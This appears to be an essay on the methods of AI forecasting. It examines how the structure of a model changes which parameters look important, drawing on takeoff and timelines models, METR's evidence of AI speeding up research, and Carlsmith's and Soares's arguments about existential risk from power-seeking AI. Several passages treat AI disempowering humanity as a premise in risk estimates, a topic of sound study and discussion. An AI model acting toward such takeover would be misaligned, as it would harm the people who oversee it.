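The August version also simulates the training of each new AI system. Earlier versions let a company benefit from better algorithms immediately, but in practice it has to train a new system to use them. Adding this step made takeoff somewhat slower. Adjusting the sliders in earlier versions could not have revealed this effect, because those versions left out the training step.

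### The speed-up at Anthropic

In November, new evidence put the model well outside its expected range. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR found scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. On those figures, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72).

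Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. They then discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate, a form of Monte Carlo filtering that uses an observation to decide which runs to keep. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives later dates, because it implies that the speed-up has been growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

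Filtering is the right way to bring new data into a simulation if the model is sound and only its parameters were wrong. When the data matches fewer than one run in 25, the model itself may be wrong, in which case the remaining runs contain the same error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the poor match in both the parameters and the equations but reached no firm conclusion.

The evidence also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions are, scores have grown 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in each case, AI alone made growth 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast, and the low end leaves little acceleration for the model to explain.

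These updates have done more to settle when AI will automate AI research than what will follow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a slower transition usually argue that AI will still have to collect data in other fields, and faster AI research at Anthropic is no evidence against that. In the AI Futures Model, the whole dispute is about one parameter, the distance from the best human researcher to an AI that matches top experts in every field. This parameter ranks high in its effect on takeoff speed, and none of the 2026 data bears on it directly.

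## How model structure decides which parameters look important

Disempowerment ranks first in most rankings of Carlsmith's premises. In the Full Takeoff Model, the training requirement ranks first, and in the AI Futures Model, it is the growth factor for time-horizon doublings. These rankings differ partly because the models answer different questions, but a ranking also depends on model structure. Even if the question and everyone's beliefs stay the same, a modeller can change the ranking by combining the steps differently, dividing them more finely, changing the shape of an equation or leaving something out.

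### Whether every step is needed

Suppose three things could go wrong with advanced AI, independently of each other, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If a catastrophe needs all three, its probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.09. If any one of them is enough, the probability of catastrophe is 1 minus the probability that none of them happens, which is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.96.

The table shows how much the probability of catastrophe changes per unit change in each of the three probabilities.

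| Probability of the failure | Effect if all three are needed | Effect if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The order of importance reverses depending on whether all three failures are needed or any one is enough. Raising a failure's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 4.5 percentage points to the total risk in the first case, but only half a point in the second. When all three are needed, the sensitivity of the risk to a failure's probability is the total risk divided by that probability, so the least likely failure matters most. When any one is enough, the sensitivity is the chance that none of the failures happens divided by the chance that this one doesn't, so the most likely failure matters most. A scenario writer would therefore build the scenarios around a different failure under each structure.

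Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, so catastrophe requires all of them to hold. Soares thinks this is backwards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he treats catastrophe as the default and lists what has to go right to avoid it. For example, a leading developer needs enough time to make its AI safe, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones. If any one failure is enough to cause catastrophe, the right-hand column of the table applies.

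Soares had made the underlying objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50%. If a catastrophe requires all *n* steps, its probability is then near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. If survival requires them instead, the same habit gives a 98.4% or 87.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% comes mainly from "his choice of which side gets the conjunctions".

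He illustrates the alternative with three conditions for surviving until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. His illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. That chance is most sensitive to the probability of having enough time to prepare, changing by 0.45 per unit change. Carlsmith's list includes preparation time only indirectly, through the 2070 deadline.

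Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many separate things to be true, which is why nobody should expect to be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark shortly after winning the lottery. He thinks the modeller should divide an argument where it naturally divides, and an AI catastrophe has at least two parts, since AI has to arrive and people then have to die because of it. He also objected that Soares's example depends mainly on the claim that survival needs all three conditions, which is far from certain.

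To see how much that claim matters, let *s* be the chance that humanity survives even if at least one condition fails. The chance of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775*s*. Soares's example has no such parameter, which amounts to setting *s* to zero. If *s* is 0.5, the chance of survival rises to 61% and *s* becomes the most influential parameter. Its effect is 0.775 per unit change, more than three times that of time to prepare (now 0.225).

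Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities. He sees humanity's competence as the main common cause. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of being competent about AI, and each of three conditions has a 90% chance of holding if humanity is competent and a 33% chance if it isn't. Each condition then has about a 50% chance overall, but all three hold together 24% of the time, against 12.5% if they were independent. The chance that all three hold is 73% with competence and under 4% without it, which makes competence a better axis than any of the conditions that depend on it.

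Soares's list also has a gap. A physicist who writes as titotal commented under the post that Soares assumes an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity, but doesn't state this as a premise. Disempowerment was among the top three premises in every ranking of the reviewers' answers to Carlsmith, so a scenario writer who switched to Soares's list would lose a premise that ranked highly.

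Carlsmith seems right that neither structure suits every argument, but the ranking then depends on a judgement about which structure to use, and no sensitivity analysis of his six premises can test that judgement. He agreed that it would be worth building versions around factors that could affect several premises at once, such as timelines, takeoff speed and civilisational competence, as long as these versions left substantial risk even if those factors turn out well. Such factors are closer to what scenario writers need than his own premises are.

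### How finely the steps are divided

People who agree that every step is needed can still divide the path differently. On a log scale, each independent premise's share of the variance is proportional to the variance of its logarithm. If a model has two premises with log-variances of 1.0 and 0.7, the first accounts for 59% of the total and ranks first. Splitting that premise into two independent, equally uncertain ones gives each a log-variance of 0.5 and a 29% share, so the undivided premise now ranks first with 41%. The ranking changes even though people's beliefs and the distribution of the risk stay the same.

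Splitting one parameter into two can change which parameter ranks first in Carlsmith's model. With the illustrative ranges used for the tornado chart, disempowerment alone accounted for 41% of the variance in the risk and alignment difficulty for 29%. An analyst could reasonably replace disempowerment with two questions, whether the failure spreads beyond the AI systems that caused it and whether people then fail to regain control. If the two are independent and equally uncertain, each accounts for 20% of the variance, and alignment difficulty ranks first.

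Merging premises has the opposite effect. Carlsmith's report includes a three-premise version of the argument, whose last premise combines serious failure, disempowerment and catastrophe. With the same ranges, that premise would account for 53% of the variance, and a scenario writer would see one dominant uncertainty about what happens after deployment.

How the argument is divided into premises also affects the probabilities that people give. Soares put the three premises of the short version at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He got 69% when he went quickly through the six-premise version, even though he had guessed in advance that his answer would fall. He gave alignment difficulty 90% instead of 95%, and the three premises that replace the last one in the short version multiply to 90% instead of 95%.

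Splitting does more harm if the parts share a cause that the analyst overlooks. Suppose all the uncertainty in the premise with a log-variance of 1.0 comes from a single cause that affects both halves equally. Each half then has a log-variance of 0.25, and the correlation between them adds the other 0.5. An analyst who samples the halves independently omits the correlation, so even their combined log-variance is only 0.5, which ranks below the premise at 0.7.

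A topic can also look more important because a modeller describes it in detail. If an analyst habitually gives every premise an equally wide range, a topic with two premises contributes twice as much variance as a topic with one. Three of the leading parameters for takeoff speed in the AI Futures Model concern research taste. That may mean taste is important, but it also reflects the developers' decision to model taste closely, and we can't separate these explanations by counting the leading parameters.

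### The shape of the growth curve

In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic had used the model to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The model gave 45% weight to faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon. In those runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

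When doublings shorten at this rate, the total time for any number of them is less than ten times the length of the first. The model's central value for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how short it was at the start. titotal objected that the forecast therefore hardly depended on what AI could currently do.

The next table shows how many months it takes AI to reach a time horizon of 10 years, which was Lifland's best guess for the horizon a superhuman coder would need. A year here means 2,000 working hours, and the figures leave out the speed-up from AI doing some of the research. The last column uses the correction that the developers proposed in their reply.

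| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Same, with slower doublings at short horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 41 | 76 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 | 1,949 |

With steady doublings, starting at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes adds 27 months. With shortening doublings, the same change adds only 4 months, and starting at 15 nanoseconds adds 8. The first doubling time still matters in both columns because every result is proportional to it.

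The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The developers think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. If a doubling takes 4.5 months when the horizon is 15 minutes, earlier doublings must have taken longer, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. With that correction, starting at 15 seconds adds 39 months, more than it would if every doubling took the same time.

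The correction is sensible, but the published program didn't include it. The horizon and the doubling time were separate inputs, so a one-at-a-time analysis of the faster-than-exponential runs would have put the starting horizon near the bottom of the ranking. The error in the forecast was probably small, because the measured range for the horizon is much narrower than the range in the table. The ranking was more prone to error, since the same parameter could look trivial or very important depending on how the modeller connected it to another.

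The 10% had no range, so it couldn't appear in the ranking, even though it controlled how much the ranked parameters mattered. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, compared with 30 months if each takes 15% less.

The developers haven't found an equation they are happy with. Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be, without first checking what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. No single percentage fits both, so by his own estimates the equation makes doublings shorten too quickly at short horizons relative to long ones. The team tried other equations, found none that was better and equally simple, and kept the original form with a central value of 8%.

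Past data isn't enough to choose between the candidates either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the measurements, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agrees that one can draw many different lines through the data. It still prefers faster-than-exponential growth, mainly on conceptual grounds, and now thinks the original weight of 45% was too low.

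### Whether labour can replace computing power

Another choice of equation affects whether AI research can accelerate without more hardware. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits output no matter how much of the other is available.

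Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to research labour and the computing power for experiments. In their model, the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to

*A*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*<sup>λ</sup>

*F* is the research effort that labour and computing power produce together. As in the Full Takeoff Model, φ describes how existing progress affects the search for more, and λ is the parallelisation penalty. Once AI can do the researchers' work, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same hardware. If labour and computing power are substitutes, *F* then grows without limit, and progress explodes if φ + λ is above 1. If they are complements, fixed hardware caps *F*, and an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because a constant number of human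 researchers could then cause an explosion.

The elasticity controls whether λ matters. Suppose φ is 0.5 and an analyst varies λ from 0.3 to 0.9. With substitutes, φ + λ goes from 0.8 to 1.4, so λ can determine whether there is a fizzle or an explosion. With complements, there is no explosion at any value of λ, so λ would score zero in a sensitivity analysis of this yes-or-no outcome.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They also estimated a second version of the equation that uses the number of experiments instead of raw computing power. In this version, they assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, so each one needs more computation as models grow.

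| Data or method | Elasticity with raw computing power | Elasticity with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Computing and labour look like substitutes when computing is measured directly, but like complements when it is measured in large experiments. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more of it per employee, but the cost of one large experiment rose faster than wages did. With experiments as the unit, the main estimate of the elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

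Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, while the rest of its column is above 1. It is only about one standard error below 1, so it doesn't show that the inputs are complements, but it does weaken the case that they are substitutes. The estimates for large experiments are more consistent, but they may all be wrong. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could badly distort these estimates.

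Whether AI research can accelerate on fixed hardware is the most important uncertainty in the model and a good candidate for a scenario axis. An analyst who chooses either version in advance, for example by setting the elasticity to 2.58, and then ranks the other parameters will miss it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a simple feedback loop in which more capable AI finds better algorithms, then adds data and the computing power needed to run AI and experiments. Each addition is a possible bottleneck that could make greater capability do less to speed up algorithmic progress. A sensitivity analysis of the simple loop would probably rank the strength of the feedback first, whereas an analysis of the larger model could divide that importance among several bottlenecks.

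### What the model leaves out

Carlsmith's premises cover whether a catastrophe happens but not what else might happen first. Froolow, whose survey and simulation of the premises were described earlier, later built a model that includes the order of events. Each run draws a date for an AI catastrophe, if there is one, a date for a solution to alignment, and dates for unrelated disasters such as a deadly pandemic or permanent totalitarian rule. Whichever event comes first determines the outcome. Froolow kept the probabilities of the premises fixed at the survey's averages, so that only the structure and its new dates could change the result.

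The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. (One sentence in Froolow's essay calls the change an increase, but the figures show a fall.)

The fall comes from uncertainty about the dates. The survey's median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe, depending on how Froolow asked, and 2060 for a solution to alignment. In a model that uses only the medians, the solution always arrives too late. But if the two dates are drawn independently from bell curves centred on 2055 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 15 years, the solution comes first in 41% of runs. Moving the solution's median five years earlier raises this to 50%, and moving it five years later lowers it to 32%. The speed of alignment research is therefore an influential parameter in this model, but the product of premises doesn't include it.

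The invention date of AI also matters more in the race model. The original product assumes that AI exists, so its risk is the same whenever AI arrives. In the race model, moving the invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because alignment researchers get more time.

The size of these effects is doubtful. Part of the reduction comes from worlds where some other disaster happens first, which doesn't make them safer. The model also treats alignment as one event that removes the risk completely, whereas real progress would probably be gradual and partial. And some respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution in their estimates of how likely AI is to cause great damage, in which case the model counts it twice. These problems affect the 6.7% figure more than the point about rankings, because any structure that includes time can rank the pace of safety work, unlike a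 plain product of premises.

Recent takeoff models also leave out some possibilities, sometimes openly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research. It doesn't cover cases in which a shortage of computing power for training or experiments prevents an explosion, which the paper calls "an important restriction". Ranking the model's parameters therefore wouldn't help answer whether such a shortage could prevent an explosion, a question that Whitfill and Wu's estimates leave open. A scenario writer would have to add that uncertainty separately.

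### Structure against parameters

A change in one forecast provides the best evidence on whether structure or parameter values matter more. With Lifland's median values, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, released eight months later, predicted December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

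| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Smaller speed-up from AI doing research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added to the model | 1 year |

The two-year item has several causes. The older model left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the pace of research would have doubled the pace of progress forever. It also overstated AI's effect on research in the years before the milestone. About half of that excess came from a bug in the code, and the rest from an optimistic way of filling in the values between today's AI and a superhuman coder.

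So new parameter values account for only about a fifth of the shift. The projections of computing power and staff are also inputs, and counting them raises the share to two fifths. These shares are approximate because the size of each step can depend on the order in which the developers make the changes. Even so, at least half of the shift came from correcting or extending the model, and varying the old parameters would not have revealed it.

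According to the AI Futures Project, corrections to the older model alone moved its median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The corrections fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, along with a few smaller ones. The bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the delay.

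But parameter values can matter just as much. Updating two inputs of the Full Takeoff Model moved its date for full automation by 11 years without changing the equations. In April 2026, revised parameter values brought the AI Futures Project's forecasts forward by about a year and a half, which undid part of the earlier delay. Structural changes may have had the larger effect in 2025 partly because the older model was then new and contained mistakes that outsiders could find quickly.

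The relative influence of structure and parameter values also varies among the risk models. Adding a race to Carlsmith's argument cut the risk by a third. That is small compared with the disagreement over his premises, where the reviewers' probabilities multiply to anything from almost zero to Soares's 69%. Changing a model so that any one failure leads to catastrophe, instead of requiring all of them, has a much larger effect. In the example with three failures, it raised the risk from 9% to 96%.

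Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters "at this stage", and the evidence from 2026 has changed that only slightly.

Modellers have some choice over what to treat as structure and what to treat as a parameter. For example, the growth factor for time-horizon doublings represents both exponential and faster growth with a single number. The model behind *AI 2027* fixed this number at one value for all the faster-than-exponential runs, while the AI Futures Model gives it a range, and there it affects the date of the automated coder more than any other parameter.

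## Checking whether a ranking survives a change of model

An analyst who can't tell which model structure is right can still check whether the ranking of parameters depends on the structure. The simplest way is to change one part of a model and rank the parameters again. More ambitious checks rank groups of parameters or include several models in one analysis.

### A model small enough to take apart

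Restructuring a model with 33 parameters is slow work. Kwa's February 2026 note for METR rebuilds the AI Futures Model with only two equations, which makes it a convenient test case. In the first, software efficiency *S* improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup> × *C*<sup>ζ</sup> × *S*<sup>1 − β</sup>

*L* is human staff, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of AI research that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets *L* / (1 − *f*) of human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power add to research. As in the larger model, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

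The second equation gives the share that AI can do. In terms of odds, it is

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* / *E*)<sup>*v*</sup>

*C* × *S* is effective compute, and *E* is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the research. The exponent *v* sets how quickly greater capability turns into automation. The share of research that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Input | Value or range |
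|---|---|
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's part of the exponents, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Staff | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

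Kwa's median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. As reported earlier, β and 1/*v* move this date most, because in the equations they strongly affect how much research and compute are needed. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes 2,100 times as much effective compute if 1/*v* is 1.5, and 2 billion times as much if it is 4.2. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient as today, keeping up the present pace of improvement takes 8 times as much research if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times as much if β is 1.

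### Swapping one equation

The first test replaces only the equation for automation. Kwa's curve never reaches 100%, whereas the one in the AI Futures Model approaches 105% by default, so in that model AI does all the coding at some finite level of effective compute. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

The next table shows the effect of adding that ceiling to his model. It also includes a version for the second test, in which automation no longer speeds up research. The dates come from running the equations with values near the middle of each range (β = 0.65, 1/*v* = 2.8, α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and 37.5% of research automated at the start of 2026).

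| Version | 99% automation | Swing from β | Swing from 1/*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's equations | Late 2032 | 5 years | 9 years |
| Ceiling of 105% | Early 2030 | 3 years | 5 years |
| Automation does not speed up research | Mid-2033 | 5 years | 10 years |

Raising the ceiling brings the date forward by almost three years and nearly halves both swings, but 1/*v* still ranks above β.

A swap can only test alternatives that somebody has thought of, and swapping one equation at a time misses interactions between equations. For example, Kwa's first equation multiplies a power of labour by a power of compute, so unlimited labour would produce unlimited research. Lifland agreed that this was a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model, where some work always remains for people. He thinks the approximation would matter in the AI Futures Model, which allows full automation of coding. The version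 with the 105% ceiling shows the problem, because its research output becomes infinite soon after the date in the table. That version can be used to date 99% automation but not to study takeoff.

Kwa's note lists seven differences between his model and the AI Futures Model. He made all seven changes at once, so comparing the two rankings can't show which change caused any given difference between them.

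### Switching a module off

The second test removes part of a model. The AI Futures Model's website has checkboxes that disable some of the model's features, so anyone can try this without programming.

In Kwa's model, switching off the effect of automation on research delays the date by only about eight months, which is surprising for a model of AI speeding up its own development. By late 2032, automation has increased the human labour on each remaining task about 60-fold, but with α at 0.2 that raises research output only 2.3-fold. Computing power has grown about 250-fold by then, which raises output 48-fold. A reader who added more bottlenecks to the model got a compatible result. The bottlenecks delayed automation by perhaps two years, but the growth of computing power and the shape of the automation curve seemed to matter more.

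Computing power can't appear in the ranking because Kwa gave it a single projected path instead of a range. If computing power and staff both stopped growing at the start of 2030, the equations would put 99% automation in the mid-2050s. That is an extreme case, but the delay is far longer than any that β or 1/*v* causes. Kwa says his forecast of automation before 2036 assumes no such halt, but a scenario writer who read only the ranking would miss that assumption.

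Switching modules off can test only the modules a model already includes. Kwa's model, which he says is a model of timelines only, does not treat research taste separately, although research taste drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. If removing a module leaves a model that no longer fits past data, the analyst should re-estimate the other parameters before ranking them.

### Ranking groups of parameters

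Splitting Carlsmith's disempowerment premise into two parts moved it out of first place. Ranking the two parts as a group puts it back in first place. Grouping also works when two models divide one quantity differently.

To find out which parameters belong on the same scenario axis, a modeller can adjust each one until it produces the same value of one output, then compare the other outputs. A developer of the AI Futures Model did this with two parameters for the time horizon. Setting the growth factor for doublings to 0.99 put the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead gave December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, because the two parameters act almost entirely through the effective compute that an automated coder needs. They therefore belong on one scenario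 axis.

A group's rank doesn't show which of its members matter, and a group can rank first just because it is broad. For example, "everything about hardware" will usually outrank "the returns to software research". The analyst should therefore define the groups before seeing the results and check whether a different grouping would change the order.

### Treating the choice of model as an input

The last test treats the choice of model as another uncertain input. Each Monte Carlo run picks a model at random, weighted by plausibility, and then draws the parameters. The choice of model gets its own sensitivity index, calculated in the same way as the others.

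The one-line model of AI progress provides a small example. In the original version, algorithmic growth is fixed at 0.5, so the time to the milestone is *g* / (*h* + 0.5). In the linked version, algorithms improve at the same rate as hardware, so the time is *g* / (2*h*). The gap *g* again ranges from 3 to 9 and hardware growth *h* from 0.25 to 0.75, with all values equally likely.

| Analysis | Gap | Hardware growth | Choice of equation |
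|---|---|---|---|
| Original equation, first-order index | 0.78 | 0.20 | |
| Linked equation, first-order index | 0.42 | 0.53 | |
| Both, equally weighted, first-order index | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Both, equally weighted, total-order index | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Switching between the equations reverses the ranking of the other two inputs, even though the choice of equation has a first-order index of only 0.01. The index is low because it depends on the difference in average time to the milestone, which is similar under both equations (6.1 and 6.6 years). It doesn't measure whether different inputs matter most under each equation. The analyst therefore needs the ranking under each equation as well as the combined one.

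AI forecasts were in a similar position at the start of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Kwa's model gave late 2032, the AI Futures Model gave the end of 2031 with Lifland's median values, and GATE gave 2034 with its own. The milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but dates this close together would produce a low index for the choice of model. They are weak evidence that the three models would rank their parameters alike.

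The weights are another judgement. In the example, hardware growth ranks first overall only if the linked equation gets at least about four fifths of the weight. Weights are especially hard to set when models are related. Kwa derived his model from the AI Futures Model, so treating the two as independent evidence would overstate the support for their shared assumptions. An analysis that picks among existing models also can't represent the chance that all of them are wrong.

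### New leaders or new names

Kwa's model has no growth factor for horizon doublings, the parameter that had the largest effect on the date of the automated coder. To tell whether this changes the ranking, one has to match each model's parameters to the real-world quantities they describe.

| Quantity in the world | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| How much effective compute must grow before AI does the work | Doubling time of the horizon, growth factor, required horizon | Share automated in 2026, 1/*v* |
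| How much harder software improvements become | β | β |
| How many staff and how much computing power developers will have | Projected paths | Projected paths |
| How quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments | Taste slope and related parameters | Absent |

The growth factor and 1/*v*, which are in the same row, both determine how much AI still has to improve. The leading parameter in this part of the ranking is therefore mostly the same in both models, under different names. A scenario writer would get the same axis from either model, something like "how much better must AI become before it can do AI research?"

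The match isn't perfect, because Kwa, to be conservative, excluded both faster-than-exponential growth of the horizon and full automation. Those exclusions remove some of the old uncertainty by assumption, which makes the dates look more certain than they are.

β is a more interesting case, because it wasn't among the leading parameters for the date of the automated coder. The two models use the same equation for it, but Lifland's median value was 0.315, close to the bottom of Kwa's range. Davidson's returns to software research, *r*, correspond to 1/β, so his value of 1.25 implies a β of 0.8. Kwa's range thus covers both of the earlier models, and β ranks high partly because their disagreement has become a parameter. The milestone is also different. Kwa's forecast is for nearly all AI research, whereas an automated coder only needs to do the coding, so diminishing returns may have longer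 to build up.

A practical way to match parameters across models is to ask which observation would settle each one. Kwa suggests using randomised trials, records of people using coding agents, and surveys of staff at AI companies to estimate the share of research that AI does. Repeating these studies, or listing what gets automated each year, would show how fast that share is growing. The same data would narrow the estimates of 1/*v* in Kwa's model and the growth factor in the other model.

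The choice of units can distort a ranking. As calculated earlier, a rise in automation from 20% to 37.5% during 2025 adds about 0.88 to the logarithm of its odds. In Kwa's note, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, which makes 1/*v* about 2.9. In a later discussion he equated the same rise in automation with a 45-fold increase in effective compute, which makes 1/*v* about 4.3, above the top of his range. The forecast barely changes, because AI then needs more effective compute to reach a given level of automation, but effective compute also grows faster. An analyst who varied 1/*v* between these two values and kept growth fixed would exaggerate the importance of 1/*v*. Ranking the yearly rise in automation itself would be better, since that is what people can observe.

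### Lifland's doubts about uplift

Kwa argued that measuring uplift directly could give much narrower ranges than extrapolating the time horizon. Lifland liked relying on uplift but doubted that the ranges would be much narrower. He thought there was very little evidence about the size of uplift, its trend, or whether Kwa's curve was the right way to translate it into automation. He also thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040.

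Kwa answered that even rough guesses about uplift, such as the 1.6 on the AI Futures Model's website, were already evidence against the latest dates. His own guess was 1.4 to 2.5. Lifland replied that the website's figure was out of date and should have been 1.8. To show how much such a correction matters, the next table repeats the earlier calculation for other values of uplift, again with AI doing 20% of the work at the start of 2025.

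| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Share automated | Year of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 2037 |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 2031 |
| 1.8 | 44% | 2030 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 2028 |

The nine-year span is less than half the 21 years Kwa found for the growth factor. So uplift helps, but Lifland was right that it leaves a lot of uncertainty, and both the 20% and the shape of the curve in the table are assumptions. Kwa accepted that better data was needed and that his overall view was less certain than his model. For him, the main remaining question was whether later automation would be as easy as early automation. The two agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026, and by August Lifland and his colleagues preferred it.

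Anthropic's November evidence, which suggested that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, tests the structure of Kwa's model as well as its parameters. His first equation says automation speeds up research by a factor of (1 / (1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup>. A factor of 1.7 requires 93% automation with α at 0.2, and 78% even with α at 0.35, the top of its range. With central values, the model predicts about 54% automation in October 2026. Either AI was already doing far more of the research than Kwa expected, or his equation understates automation's effect. If the equation is wrong, so is the finding that AI's feedback on research hardly affects the date.

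### What climate economists found

Nobody seems to have run several AI takeoff models on the same inputs. Climate economists have done this with models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate.

Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, compared six models. The pathways are standard storylines for climate research. The researchers changed five groups of inputs from their values in a middle pathway to those in a more sustainable one, and to those in a fragmented world with slower growth. The models contain different parameters, so the teams aligned them on quantities they all produce, such as energy use per dollar of output.

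The teams measured each group's total effect, including interactions, with the same two-case method used earlier to test Carlsmith's premises. This took only 23 runs per model for each climate policy. The table gives the median total effect on carbon dioxide emissions from 2010 to 2050 without a climate policy, with the range across models in brackets.

| Group of inputs | Towards the sustainable pathway | Towards the fragmented pathway |
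|---|---|---|
| Energy used per dollar of output | −10% (−18 to −6) | +9% (2 to 29) |
| Income per person | +5% (3 to 8) | −9% (−21 to −3) |
| Availability of fossil fuels | −2% (−8 to 0) | +4% (0 to 8) |
| Low-carbon technology | −2% (−6 to 2) | +2% (0 to 6) |
| Population | −1% (−2 to 0) | 0% (−1 to 1) |

Energy use and income rank highest in both columns, even if governments set a carbon price. Their order is less stable. In the fragmented pathway they tie until 2050, but from 2050 to 2090 income lowers emissions by 44% while energy use raises them by 24%. Marangoni and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on how far apart the pathways are. Population ranks last partly because population projections differ little before 2050. When the researchers adjusted for the size of each change, fossil fuels and technology became more important.

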